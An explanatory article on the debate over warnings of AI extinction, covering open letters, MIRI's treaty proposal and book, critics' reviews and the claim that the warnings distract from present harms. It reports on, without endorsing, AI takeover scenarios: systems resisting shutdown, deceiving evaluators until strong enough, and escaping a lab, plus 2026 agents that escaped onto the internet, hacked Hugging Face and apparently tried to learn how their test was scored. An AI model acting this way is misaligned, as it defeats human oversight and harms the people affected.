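# The dispute over AGI alarmism: how researchers, the public and policymakers receive warnings about superintelligence

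## Who warns about superintelligence and who objects

"AGI alarmism" is a critics' name for public warnings that artificial intelligence more capable than humans could, perhaps within a few years, escape human control and kill everyone. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award (computing's highest prize) for the methods behind modern AI, issue such warnings. So do the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most advanced systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio, has dismissed the danger for years. Other objectors, who agree with him on little else, include the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, left-wing journalists and an adviser to President Trump. The two sides disagree about motives and consequences at least as much as about the facts.

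### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work humans can do, though definitions vary. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the opening of a magazine feature on people who warn about AI, defines it loosely as technology that can do whatever humans can do, "and better". Adding "and better" brings this definition closer to superintelligence, which means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

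Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. People who fear extinction worry that if developers build a superintelligence before they know how to align it, it may pursue goals that nobody chose and could anticipate attempts to switch it off.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as people surviving but never regaining control from machines. A person's p(doom) is the probability they put on AI causing such a catastrophe. The expression seems to go back to a 2009 comment on the web forum LessWrong, and it spread in 2023. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put his at 25%, LeCun below 0.01%, and the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95%. These figures are hard to compare because people mean different things by doom and have different periods in mind. In April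 2023, for example, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave two estimates that could each be called his p(doom): about 50% for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about 20% for extinction.

Present harms are the damage AI does now, such as discrimination, misinformation, job loss, surveillance and pollution from data centers.

### Four public statements

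In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a letter that almost anyone in the field could sign. The letter recommended more research on making AI safe and useful, and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not mention extinction or superintelligence, though the accompanying research document discusses the possibility of losing control of a superintelligence.

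That mildness was deliberate, because Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the institute, wanted common ground between researchers who feared superintelligence and others, such as Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided press coverage of the risks was giving the field a bad name. He succeeded, and the signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Yudkowsky, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, as well as LeCun and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who now oppose the warnings.

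The next letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked for far more. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit. The demand was narrower than many people thought. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that it covered neither AI research in general nor products already on the market.

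Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter included Bengio, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 names on March 29; by May 5 there were 27,565, and the institute later counted 31,810. The letter covers both present harms and extinction, raising propaganda and the automation of jobs before nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Its first reference is to a paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, although Gebru became a prominent critic of extinction warnings.

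Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no measures. The researcher David Krueger had suggested one sentence instead of a letter because more people could agree to it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the purpose was to make severe risks easier to talk about and to let experts who worried about them see how many others did. Hinton, Bengio, Bill Gates and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben signed, as did the heads of three leading labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. Nobody from Meta's leadership had signed at the launch, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

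On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, is a copy of the launch announcement that the institute's website dates to March 2026. It lists signatories from well outside computer science, including Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry, two evangelical leaders and Mike Mullen, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories on the first day, and there were over 50,000 when the Center for AI Safety's *AI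 Safety Newsletter 65* went out. Later totals on the institute's pages range from 71,390 to 134,015.

The statement describes superintelligence as outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the announcement uses "most". The difference matters for a ban because a system could outperform humans on most tasks years before it did so on essentially all of them.

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the one-sentence warning, which required nothing of them. None of the three appears among the prominent names published with the pause letter or in the announcement of the proposed prohibition. These experts therefore agree much more about the worry than about any remedy. The missing names do not prove bad faith, since a person can fear a technology and still think a unilateral stop would be useless.

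### Four positions

Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity, is the best-known advocate of halting development. He and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the argument in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Tegmark's institute wants a prohibition with conditions for lifting it. Russell, who supports the prohibition, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures first. In *New Statement Calls for Not Building Superintelligence*, one supporter of the 2025 statement wants the risk of everyone dying to be very low before anyone proceeds: "Not zero, but far lower than it is now". Street protesters, including the group Stop AI, also want a halt.

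Some people who warn about the technology also keep building it. Amodei left OpenAI because he thought the company was not taking the dangers seriously enough, and then co-founded Anthropic, a competitor. OpenAI's founders and backers had earlier acted partly from fear that Google would control the technology, according to *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the camps by the news agency AFP, published by eNCA. On this view, somebody will build the technology, so it should be somebody careful, but critics say it is hypocritical to build what one warns about.

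In September 2026 Amodei published an essay warning that within six to twelve months a swarm of autonomous AI agents might be able to take over the internet through networks of hijacked computers. He asked for slower upgrades to the most advanced models, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, common safety standards and international coordination. Altman and Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, endorsed the call, according to *五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏* (roughly, "Five men's 'AI doomsday' show"), a 2026 essay on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

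One group of critics puts present harms first. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She finds the timing of the September warnings suspicious, because they came just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. The technology critic Paris Marx calls the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline", and the science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, treats it as a story the industry has imposed. Gebru and other AI ethics researchers hold related views. Obsolete points out that this camp also favors regulation. Its members tend to think others exaggerate the pace of progress, and many have written off AGI as science fiction or a scam.

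People who want AI development to carry on hold one or both of two beliefs. The first is that the danger is small. LeCun rates it below that of an asteroid strike, and the psychologist Steven Pinker has argued at length that AI may not be so dangerous. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker separates "AI safety" from "AI doom". The second belief is that slowing down would do more damage than the risk itself. Huang's advice is to "run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report relayed in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, argues that small companies cannot absorb the costs of safety rules. The camp also includes the investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, who was Trump's AI czar. Many in this camp, whom AFP calls accelerationists, accuse people who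 warn about superintelligence of fronting for companies that want regulation to crush their competitors.

Many people don't fit any of these camps. Bengio signed all four statements, yet in the announcement of the proposed prohibition he wrote about how "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The software engineer Grady Booch signed the pause letter but nine months later gave his p(doom) as about zero, so he can hardly have signed out of fear of extinction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, rejects the choice between present and future harms and says that societies can manage several risks at once. Musk has signed letters calling for caution and runs an AI company, and almost everyone who describes the camps mentions him in each one.

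### "Alarmist" and "doomer"

Critics were using the word "alarmist" within a year of the 2015 letter. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", who had won 27% of a public vote among ten nominees. ITIF (2016) singled out Musk and Hawking, and complained that they were distracting people from AI's benefits and might frighten off investment. Ten years later, Lennard also complained of distraction, but from AI's harms.

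"Doomer" is older than this dispute. Internet forums of the 2000s used it for people who expected oil to run out and civilization to collapse as a result. Critics of AI warnings later adopted it. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* applies it to Altman, among others, and pairs it with "AI panic". The word then moved into politics. After the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, Sacks said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and conservative commentary also uses the term, as in Welborn's *Super Intelligence Doomers Want to Control a Monster That Doesn’t Exist* (2026). By September 2026 news organizations were using it as an ordinary noun, for example in Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026). A few people accept the label cheerfully, but many of those it describes would rather call themselves advocates of AI safety.

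The label "doomer" is too broad because it describes what people fear but not what they want done about it. AFP's guide lists Amodei and Yudkowsky under the same heading, although Amodei is taking an AI company public and Yudkowsky wants such companies to stop.

### Four questions that get mixed up

The dispute involves four questions: whether the warnings are true, whether the people who issue them are sincere, whether the warnings draw attention away from other problems, and whether they change what governments do. Answering one does not settle the others. For example, an executive with shares to sell may issue a correct warning, and legislators may act on a false warning from a sincere researcher.

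In practice, people combine claims about whether the warnings are true with claims about their effects, sometimes in a single statement. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI quoted in Obsolete, said after GPT-5 that talk of AGI arriving soon had distracted people, done harm and was "now effectively proven wrong". Only the last of these claims is about truth, and it is about timing. Russell, for one, says that his case "isn't about imminence".

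The Chinese essay makes a different leap, from the speakers' motives to the substance of the debate. Its author, who writes as Haoran, argues that Anthropic wants a reputation for safety before its stock market listing, that OpenAI needs an excuse to delay its own, and that Musk gains from any slowdown because xAI is behind. Haoran concludes from this that the debate has nothing to do with humanity's fate. But Haoran also finds interests on the other side, since Huang sells the chips and Trump had midterm elections coming. Dismissing everyone with an interest would rule out all of these speakers and leave the technical question unresolved.

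Others keep the questions separate. Lennard says explicitly that her argument holds whatever the executives believe. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) does not judge the predictions. Wennerberg presumes that safety researchers mean what they say, asks why so few outsiders listen, and partly blames how the warnings are delivered. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, in the tone of "a fun little factoid". The researcher Buck Shlegeris mentioned a possible 20% chance of death, enslavement or serious disruption within a year in a long and heavily qualified post.

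Even exchanges that begin with whether the warnings are true seldom stay on that question. When the blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate in autumn 2026, Pinker declined and sent a list of reasons to think AI might not be so dangerous. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" before promising to answer those reasons.

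## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's case for a halt and how researchers judged it

The most uncompromising warnings come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley. Its leaders believe that anyone who builds a superintelligence with present methods will kill everybody, and they want governments to prevent this by treaty. Several of their sharpest reviewers also worry about superintelligence, so it is fairly clear where the two sides disagree.

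### From research to public warning

Yudkowsky founded the organization in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He soon decided he was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It worked on mathematical theory from 2013 and on a more engineering-heavy program from 2017. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this program had "largely failed". On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity", ostensibly as an April Fool's joke.

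Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, explained MIRI's next change of direction in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected, and they became more pessimistic about how much time was left. In a poll in autumn 2023, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was nine years until AGI. But the public had also been more receptive to warnings than the staff expected. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide moratorium was TIME's most visited page for a week, and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking Bourgon and the other guests for their p(doom).

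MIRI therefore put policy and communication ahead of research. Bourgon wrote that such efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan seemed worse. One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's real advantage, and that the debate lacked technical evidence for government advisers and lab decision makers more than it lacked philosophical arguments for the public.

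MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy* says the institute aims to convince major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Well-wishers had advised the staff to be diplomatic and stay within the Overton window, the range of proposals that respectable people will discuss. The staff answered that they wanted to "shatter it". They argued that other groups were already lobbying pragmatically, and that politicians would compromise away any strong law unless they understood that the alternative was everyone's death, including their own children's. The staff accepted that they might lose some invitations by being blunt.

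The strategy also proposed a short book for general readers, which appeared in September 2025. In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign with a video meant for cinemas. In *rcc's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, rcc (2026) complained that the campaign never defined superintelligence or explained why it would kill anyone.

### The treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) presents a draft agreement for the halt that MIRI wants, led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped without making others comply, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up.

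The draft treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, leaving smaller runs unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the treaty would forbid training another like it, although people could keep using existing models. The draft would also ban some research on algorithms, because researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation.

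So that inspectors know where the chips are, anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Enforcement would begin with sanctions and export controls. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in their book, arguing that the allied countries should bomb a rogue state's data centers even if that state threatens nuclear war, according to Scott Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025).

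Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also say that the political will for it does not exist. As a fallback, MIRI proposes that governments prepare an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop development later if they decide to.

### The argument of the book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a conditional claim and says little about dates. But Soares has discussed dates elsewhere. In *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, Gioino (2026) reports that he thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. The book's argument has four main premises.

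1. **Engineers grow AI systems; they do not design them.** A training program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Nobody can read the weights and work out what the model will do. The authors compare engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but not how its DNA will shape its behavior.

2. **Training does not fix what a system will want.** "Want" here describes behavior, in the sense that the chess program Stockfish defends its queen as if it wanted to win. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks makes it pursue goals, but they may not be the goals its trainers had in mind. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, and humans invented contraception. Similarly, a chatbot trained to keep people talking might, once it had the power, replace them with artificial partners that it found more satisfying.

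3. **A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.** It could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and invent weapons that nobody foresaw. The authors picture cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army. The machine would not need to hate anyone, since people could die as a side effect of whatever it was doing.

4. **There is no second try.** Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures. If a system that can kill everyone fails, nobody survives to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that experience with weaker systems will not prepare anyone for this test.

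Opaque systems, unreliable goals and overwhelming power are enough for a serious risk. The institute's conclusion that everyone would die also depends on its claim that there is no second try. If developers could watch slightly weaker systems go wrong and correct the fault, the difficulty of alignment might mean only delay and expense. To be nearly certain of extinction, the institute has to assume both that the first dangerous system will have the wrong goals and that nothing learned earlier will prevent it.

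The case for the treaty does not depend on that certainty. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction, a figure they say many experts accept, would justify a halt. But a halt also has to work better than the alternatives, such as continuing carefully and studying each generation of AI. Whether that approach is reckless depends mostly on whether humanity could recover from a failure and try again.

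### Endorsements

The book won MIRI praise from well outside its usual circle. The geneticist George Church, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke recommended it. So did former national security officials, including Jon Wolfsthal, who advised Obama on nuclear weapons and found the book a compelling case that AGI would almost certainly annihilate humanity.

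People who recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* did not always agree with it, though. The book's website quotes Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, as "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction", although he thought the proposals deserved serious consideration. Published endorsements also leave out everyone who declined to give one. MIRI's *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) reports that many serving officials and congressional staff declined to comment publicly, often after praising the book in private. The endorsements are therefore better evidence that respectable people were willing to be publicly associated with the argument than that they believed its conclusion.

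### Reviewers who accept the risk but not the certainty

The most damaging reviews came from people who already feared superintelligence. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier disputes the book's claim that humanity will get no second try. She argues that the claim depends on "fast takeoff", the idea that AI will jump quickly from below human ability to far above it at nearly everything. By her count, the book spends two sentences on this idea. If progress is gradual, in her view, today's systems will resemble the dangerous ones closely enough to be worth studying, and engineers will get many attempts.

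The record on sudden jumps in AI ability is mixed. *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to its views (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), cites the board game Go, where programs went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. Language models have improved more gradually. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would pass from the level of a village idiot to Einstein's in almost no time, but Collier observes that it has spent plenty of time in between.

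Alexander has the same complaint about the book's central story, in which an AI called Sable takes over the world. Sable's ability jumps because of a new technique for getting smarter by running on more chips at once. Alexander thinks the technique was invented for the story to produce the jump that other researchers doubt. He prefers scenarios in which several competing AIs improve over years, and he puts his p(doom) below 25%. He would still recommend the book to ordinary readers.

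Yudkowsky told Collier that his argument does not depend on fast takeoff. He has a point, because even slow progress must eventually produce a first system that could kill everyone. In their online supplement, he and Soares say that an AI weak enough to test safely operates "under a different regime" from such a system, so relying on methods developed on the weaker AI would be like trusting a Mars probe tested only on Earth. But this shows only that a threshold exists. Kraus (2025) replies in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky and Soares never show why systems on either side of the threshold should differ so much. If they differ only a little, most of what engineers learned beforehand would still apply.

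Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the hope that AI could help solve alignment. They argue that any AI able to find the solution alone would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans cannot tell good proposals from bad ones. Kraus calls the second claim bold and finds it hard to rule out a middle stage in which AI is clever enough to help and still safe to use.

The premise about what AI will want met several objections. Kraus points out that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, run tests and make changes. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025), a reviewer for the US magazine *The Argument* asks why developers could not build a superintelligence that answers questions brilliantly and has no long-term goals of its own. The book replies that training an AI to succeed also trains it to want things, and that companies are deliberately building agents that act on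 their own because such agents make money. This is persuasive about what companies will try to do, but it doesn't establish that the resulting goals will almost always be lethal. The reviewer was as uncertain about that after reading the book as before.

Few reviewers deny that engineers grow AI systems, but Collier doubts that this supports the conclusion. Yudkowsky was already predicting alien goals in 2006, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand. Modern models are also trained on human writing, and their motives for misbehaving have been fairly familiar. The book's example of strangeness is a 2023 Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage, and developers have since made that kind of open hostility rare. Collier expects Yudkowsky and Soares to answer that fixes for small models will not work on far more capable ones. She agrees, but thinks they should have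 told readers the fixes exist.

Reviewers split on whether a superintelligence would win against humans. The reviewer in The Argument thinks it plainly would, and compares human plans to contain it with five-year-olds' plots to steal cookies from their parents. Kraus thinks intelligence is not the same as power, and argues that better security could stop an AI from copying itself or reaching a biology lab, other AIs could watch it, and inventing new weapons might take slow physical experiments. The authors reply that a superintelligence would learn far more from existing data and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. They add that nobody would know how to keep the AIs watching it loyal either.

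### Reviewers who see no scientific case

Other critics reject the method. In *The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker calls Yudkowsky and Soares earnest but "just wrong", and says they have no evidence-based scientific case. Jacob Aron, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book for New Scientist, found the argument fatally flawed and would rather see the effort go to problems such as climate change. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call the case for doom unfalsifiable. They have a stake in the dispute, since they published the essay through their company, Mechanize, and begin it by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world.

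The complaint is strongest against the claims about goals and about having only one try, where the book relies on analogies to evolution, space probes and nuclear reactors. An analogy can show that a danger is possible, but not how likely it is. Kraus shows how easily such comparisons can support the opposite conclusion by pointing out that nuclear weapons were developed from explosives, whereas superintelligence would be developed from mostly harmless chat assistants.

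MIRI answers that decisive evidence will come too late. It writes in its communications strategy that nobody can really demonstrate the most worrying abilities, and that "by the time they can, it will be too late". That could be true, and a danger can be real even if it is hard to test for. But an argument that cannot be tested in advance has to rest entirely on its reasoning, and sympathetic readers found gaps in MIRI's reasoning. This makes near-certainty harder to defend. The gaps do not make the conclusion false, and someone may still fill them.

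### "AI as Normal Technology" and Yann LeCun

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the fullest alternative account in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish inventing an AI method from building products on it and from organizations' slow adoption of those products. Factories needed decades to benefit from electric motors because they first had to reorganize their buildings and work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and armies to adopt AI slowly too, because mistakes there have serious consequences.

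This challenges the premises that a superintelligence would win and that there is no second try. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that power is what matters, and that a capable system has only as much of it as people give it. They expect that an AI would have to prove reliable at lesser tasks before anyone trusted it with something important, and that any tendency to pursue instructions in destructive ways would show up in those tasks. They also doubt that AI can greatly outdo trained people at forecasting world events, because so much of what happens is unpredictable. They recommend building resilience through audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access and better defenses generally. They oppose treaties like the one MIRI proposes, which they think would concentrate AI in a few hands and make society more fragile.

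One answer is that a deceptive system would pass the trial period. The chatbot in the book says whatever pleases its makers until it is strong enough to stop. Another is that people are not so careful. The Argument's reviewer notes that programmers already paste in AI-written code and run it unsupervised. The most important answer is that slow adoption by hospitals and banks offers little protection from a system that escapes from the laboratory while its developers are still testing it.

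LeCun made his objection earlier, in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), where he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. In their view, humans have that drive because they evolved as social animals competing with one another, and machines did not. LeCun also thinks that language models understand too little of the physical world to reach human-level intelligence. He expects engineers to build guardrails into the objectives of the systems that replace them and to improve the design, as they did with jet engines.

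Russell answered the point about domination in a public exchange with LeCun that year. He argued that a robot sent to fetch coffee needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is off. LeCun replied that its designers would add safeguards to its objective. His reply assumes that engineers can write down the machine's objective, which Yudkowsky and Soares say present methods do not allow. LeCun largely agrees with them about language models, which he also considers hard to control, but they disagree about whether such models can lead to superintelligence. The book's claim covers only AI built with "anything remotely like current techniques", so the kind of machine LeCun wants might fall outside it.

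### The premises after the events of 2026

In 2024 LeCun said that before worrying about superintelligence, people needed some hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. That comparison now looks wrong for work done on a computer. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describe Anthropic's Mythos model as having the hacking ability of a nation-state. Sable, the AI in the book, can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and in November 2026 people using AI did prove it. These achievements make it easier to believe that current methods could produce superintelligence, but they are weaker evidence about LeCun's doubts regarding the physical world and about whether a superintelligence would win a war.

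Events in 2026 gave more direct evidence about AI systems' goals. Starting in May, agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet, and in July some of them hacked the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face. Nobody had trained them to do that, which supports the claim that training does not determine a system's goals. But the goals were not very alien. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026) found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how their test was scored. That fits Collier's view of AI motives at least as well as the book's.

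Kraus had thought it implausible that the world would fail to respond to the warning signs, as it does in the Sable story. He was partly right, since outside evaluators investigated, and AI company chiefs and more than a thousand employees called for a possible slowdown. But according to Yudkowsky and colleagues, OpenAI did not begin to disclose the problem until the end of July, and the public did not learn how serious it was until August.

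Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there will be no second try. Collier and Kraus expect safety to improve as people survive failures and study them, which is what happened when OpenAI's agents failed. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that those agents were never able to kill everyone, so the real test is still to come. An accident that people survive could not refute that reply. The two sides still disagree about how closely the first AI that could kill everyone will resemble the ones people have already studied.

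## Arguments that the warnings distract, advertise or backfire

Many critics of extinction warnings object to what the warnings do to the people who hear them, so they don't need to settle how the first dangerous AI will behave. They say the warnings draw attention away from present harms, help AI companies sell their products, help those companies obtain favorable rules, and use up public trust. Critics made all four complaints again in September 2026, when a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". Hubinger's estimate and Amodei's essay followed within days.

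### Distraction from present harms

The best-known statement of the distraction claim came three days after the pause letter of March 2023, from researchers whose paper on language models, "Stochastic Parrots", the letter had cited. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) welcomed some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify machine-made media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They argued that such hype draws readers' attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from exploited workers, stolen data, fake media and the concentration of power. They also argued that it leads readers to blame the software instead of the company that built it. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products put out.

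They also said the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing, which is too strong. The letter raised the issue of propaganda, and the watermarks it proposed, which they liked, are a remedy for fake media.

In June 2023, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, published in the journal Nature, argued that fear of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to control it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. The article said this fear also lets executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, told the journal that letters from industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

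Ball made a similar complaint after Coxon's resignation. When Hinton told a BBC interviewer that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", she replied only "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks politicians and journalists have few means of questioning technologists, so the people who build AI decide what the argument is about. He would rather dispute the framing than the probabilities. Not everyone in this camp dismisses the long-term danger. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), written on behalf of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, takes it seriously but argues that extreme positions about superintelligence get in the way of governing AI well.

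The most careful reply comes from a group made up mostly of philosophers. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the objection as a formal argument with two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, lets companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI.
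2. If it has those effects, it distracts people from the harms AI does today.

For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether the warnings cause it, and whether it would distract anyone. They found little support. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the alarm. Executives also dominate policy debates in other industries, where they usually play risks down. President Biden's executive order on AI still covered bias, fraud and job loss, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

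Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so this verdict is not neutral. The veto is also weaker evidence than it seems, because California's legislators had to pass the bill before the governor could reject it, and so had already spent time on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some choices do conflict. For example, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction.

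Narayanan, a prominent critic of the warnings, has since said he was wrong that they distract individuals or the advocacy groups that influence policy. When the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared in May 2023, he and two colleagues asked whether the threat was as pressing as war or climate change. They wrote in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that industry leaders who believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centers at once.

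Calling extinction risk a distraction also assumes that it deserves less attention than it gets. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) objected to critics treating the question as one for the distant future, and argued that the journal *Nature* had failed to consider what would follow if it was wrong. If the risk is real, shifting some attention to it could be an improvement, so evidence of a shift would not by itself show that the warnings did harm.

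### Four kinds of crowding out

Crowding out happens when attention to one problem falls because attention to another rises. Critics use "distraction" for at least four kinds of crowding out, each involving a different scarce resource.

BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) describes how misinformation and threats to privacy can seem trivial next to the end of humanity. But the amount people can worry isn't fixed, and someone who comes to fear one danger from AI may find others easier to believe in. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested for this kind of distraction in 10,800 people and found no loss of concern about present harms.

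**News coverage.** Front pages have limited room, so doomsday stories can displace others. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) accuses the press of obsessing over doomsday while missing a deadlier problem, that the regulators meant to protect the public no longer function. But a big story can also persuade editors to assign more reporters to AI, and those reporters will write about other things too.

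Alignment research takes money from research on discrimination only if the money would otherwise have gone there. A government agency that funds both out of one fixed budget has to choose between them, but a donor who would otherwise have paid for malaria nets takes nothing from research on discrimination.

**Lawmakers' time.** An essay in Scientific American accuses company laboratories of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to turn regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission under Biden, warned in September 2026 that debates about new laws should not distract officials from enforcing existing ones, but she added that they could do both (Lind, 2026, *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*).

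Some measures address both present harms and longer-term dangers, which weakens the argument that warnings about the second crowd out attention to the first, particularly among lawmakers. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) gives audits, safety standards and human oversight as examples. An auditor who can inspect a model for discrimination can also inspect it for dangerous abilities. Blake Richards and colleagues, who are skeptical of extinction warnings, argued in Noema that work on present concerns would also reduce longer-term dangers, since a flawed and not very intelligent system connected to nuclear weapons could kill millions. Narayanan observes that AI safety and AI ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's efforts, although they are generally unwilling to work together. There is less overlap for measures such as a ban on superintelligence, which would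 not fix a biased hiring program.

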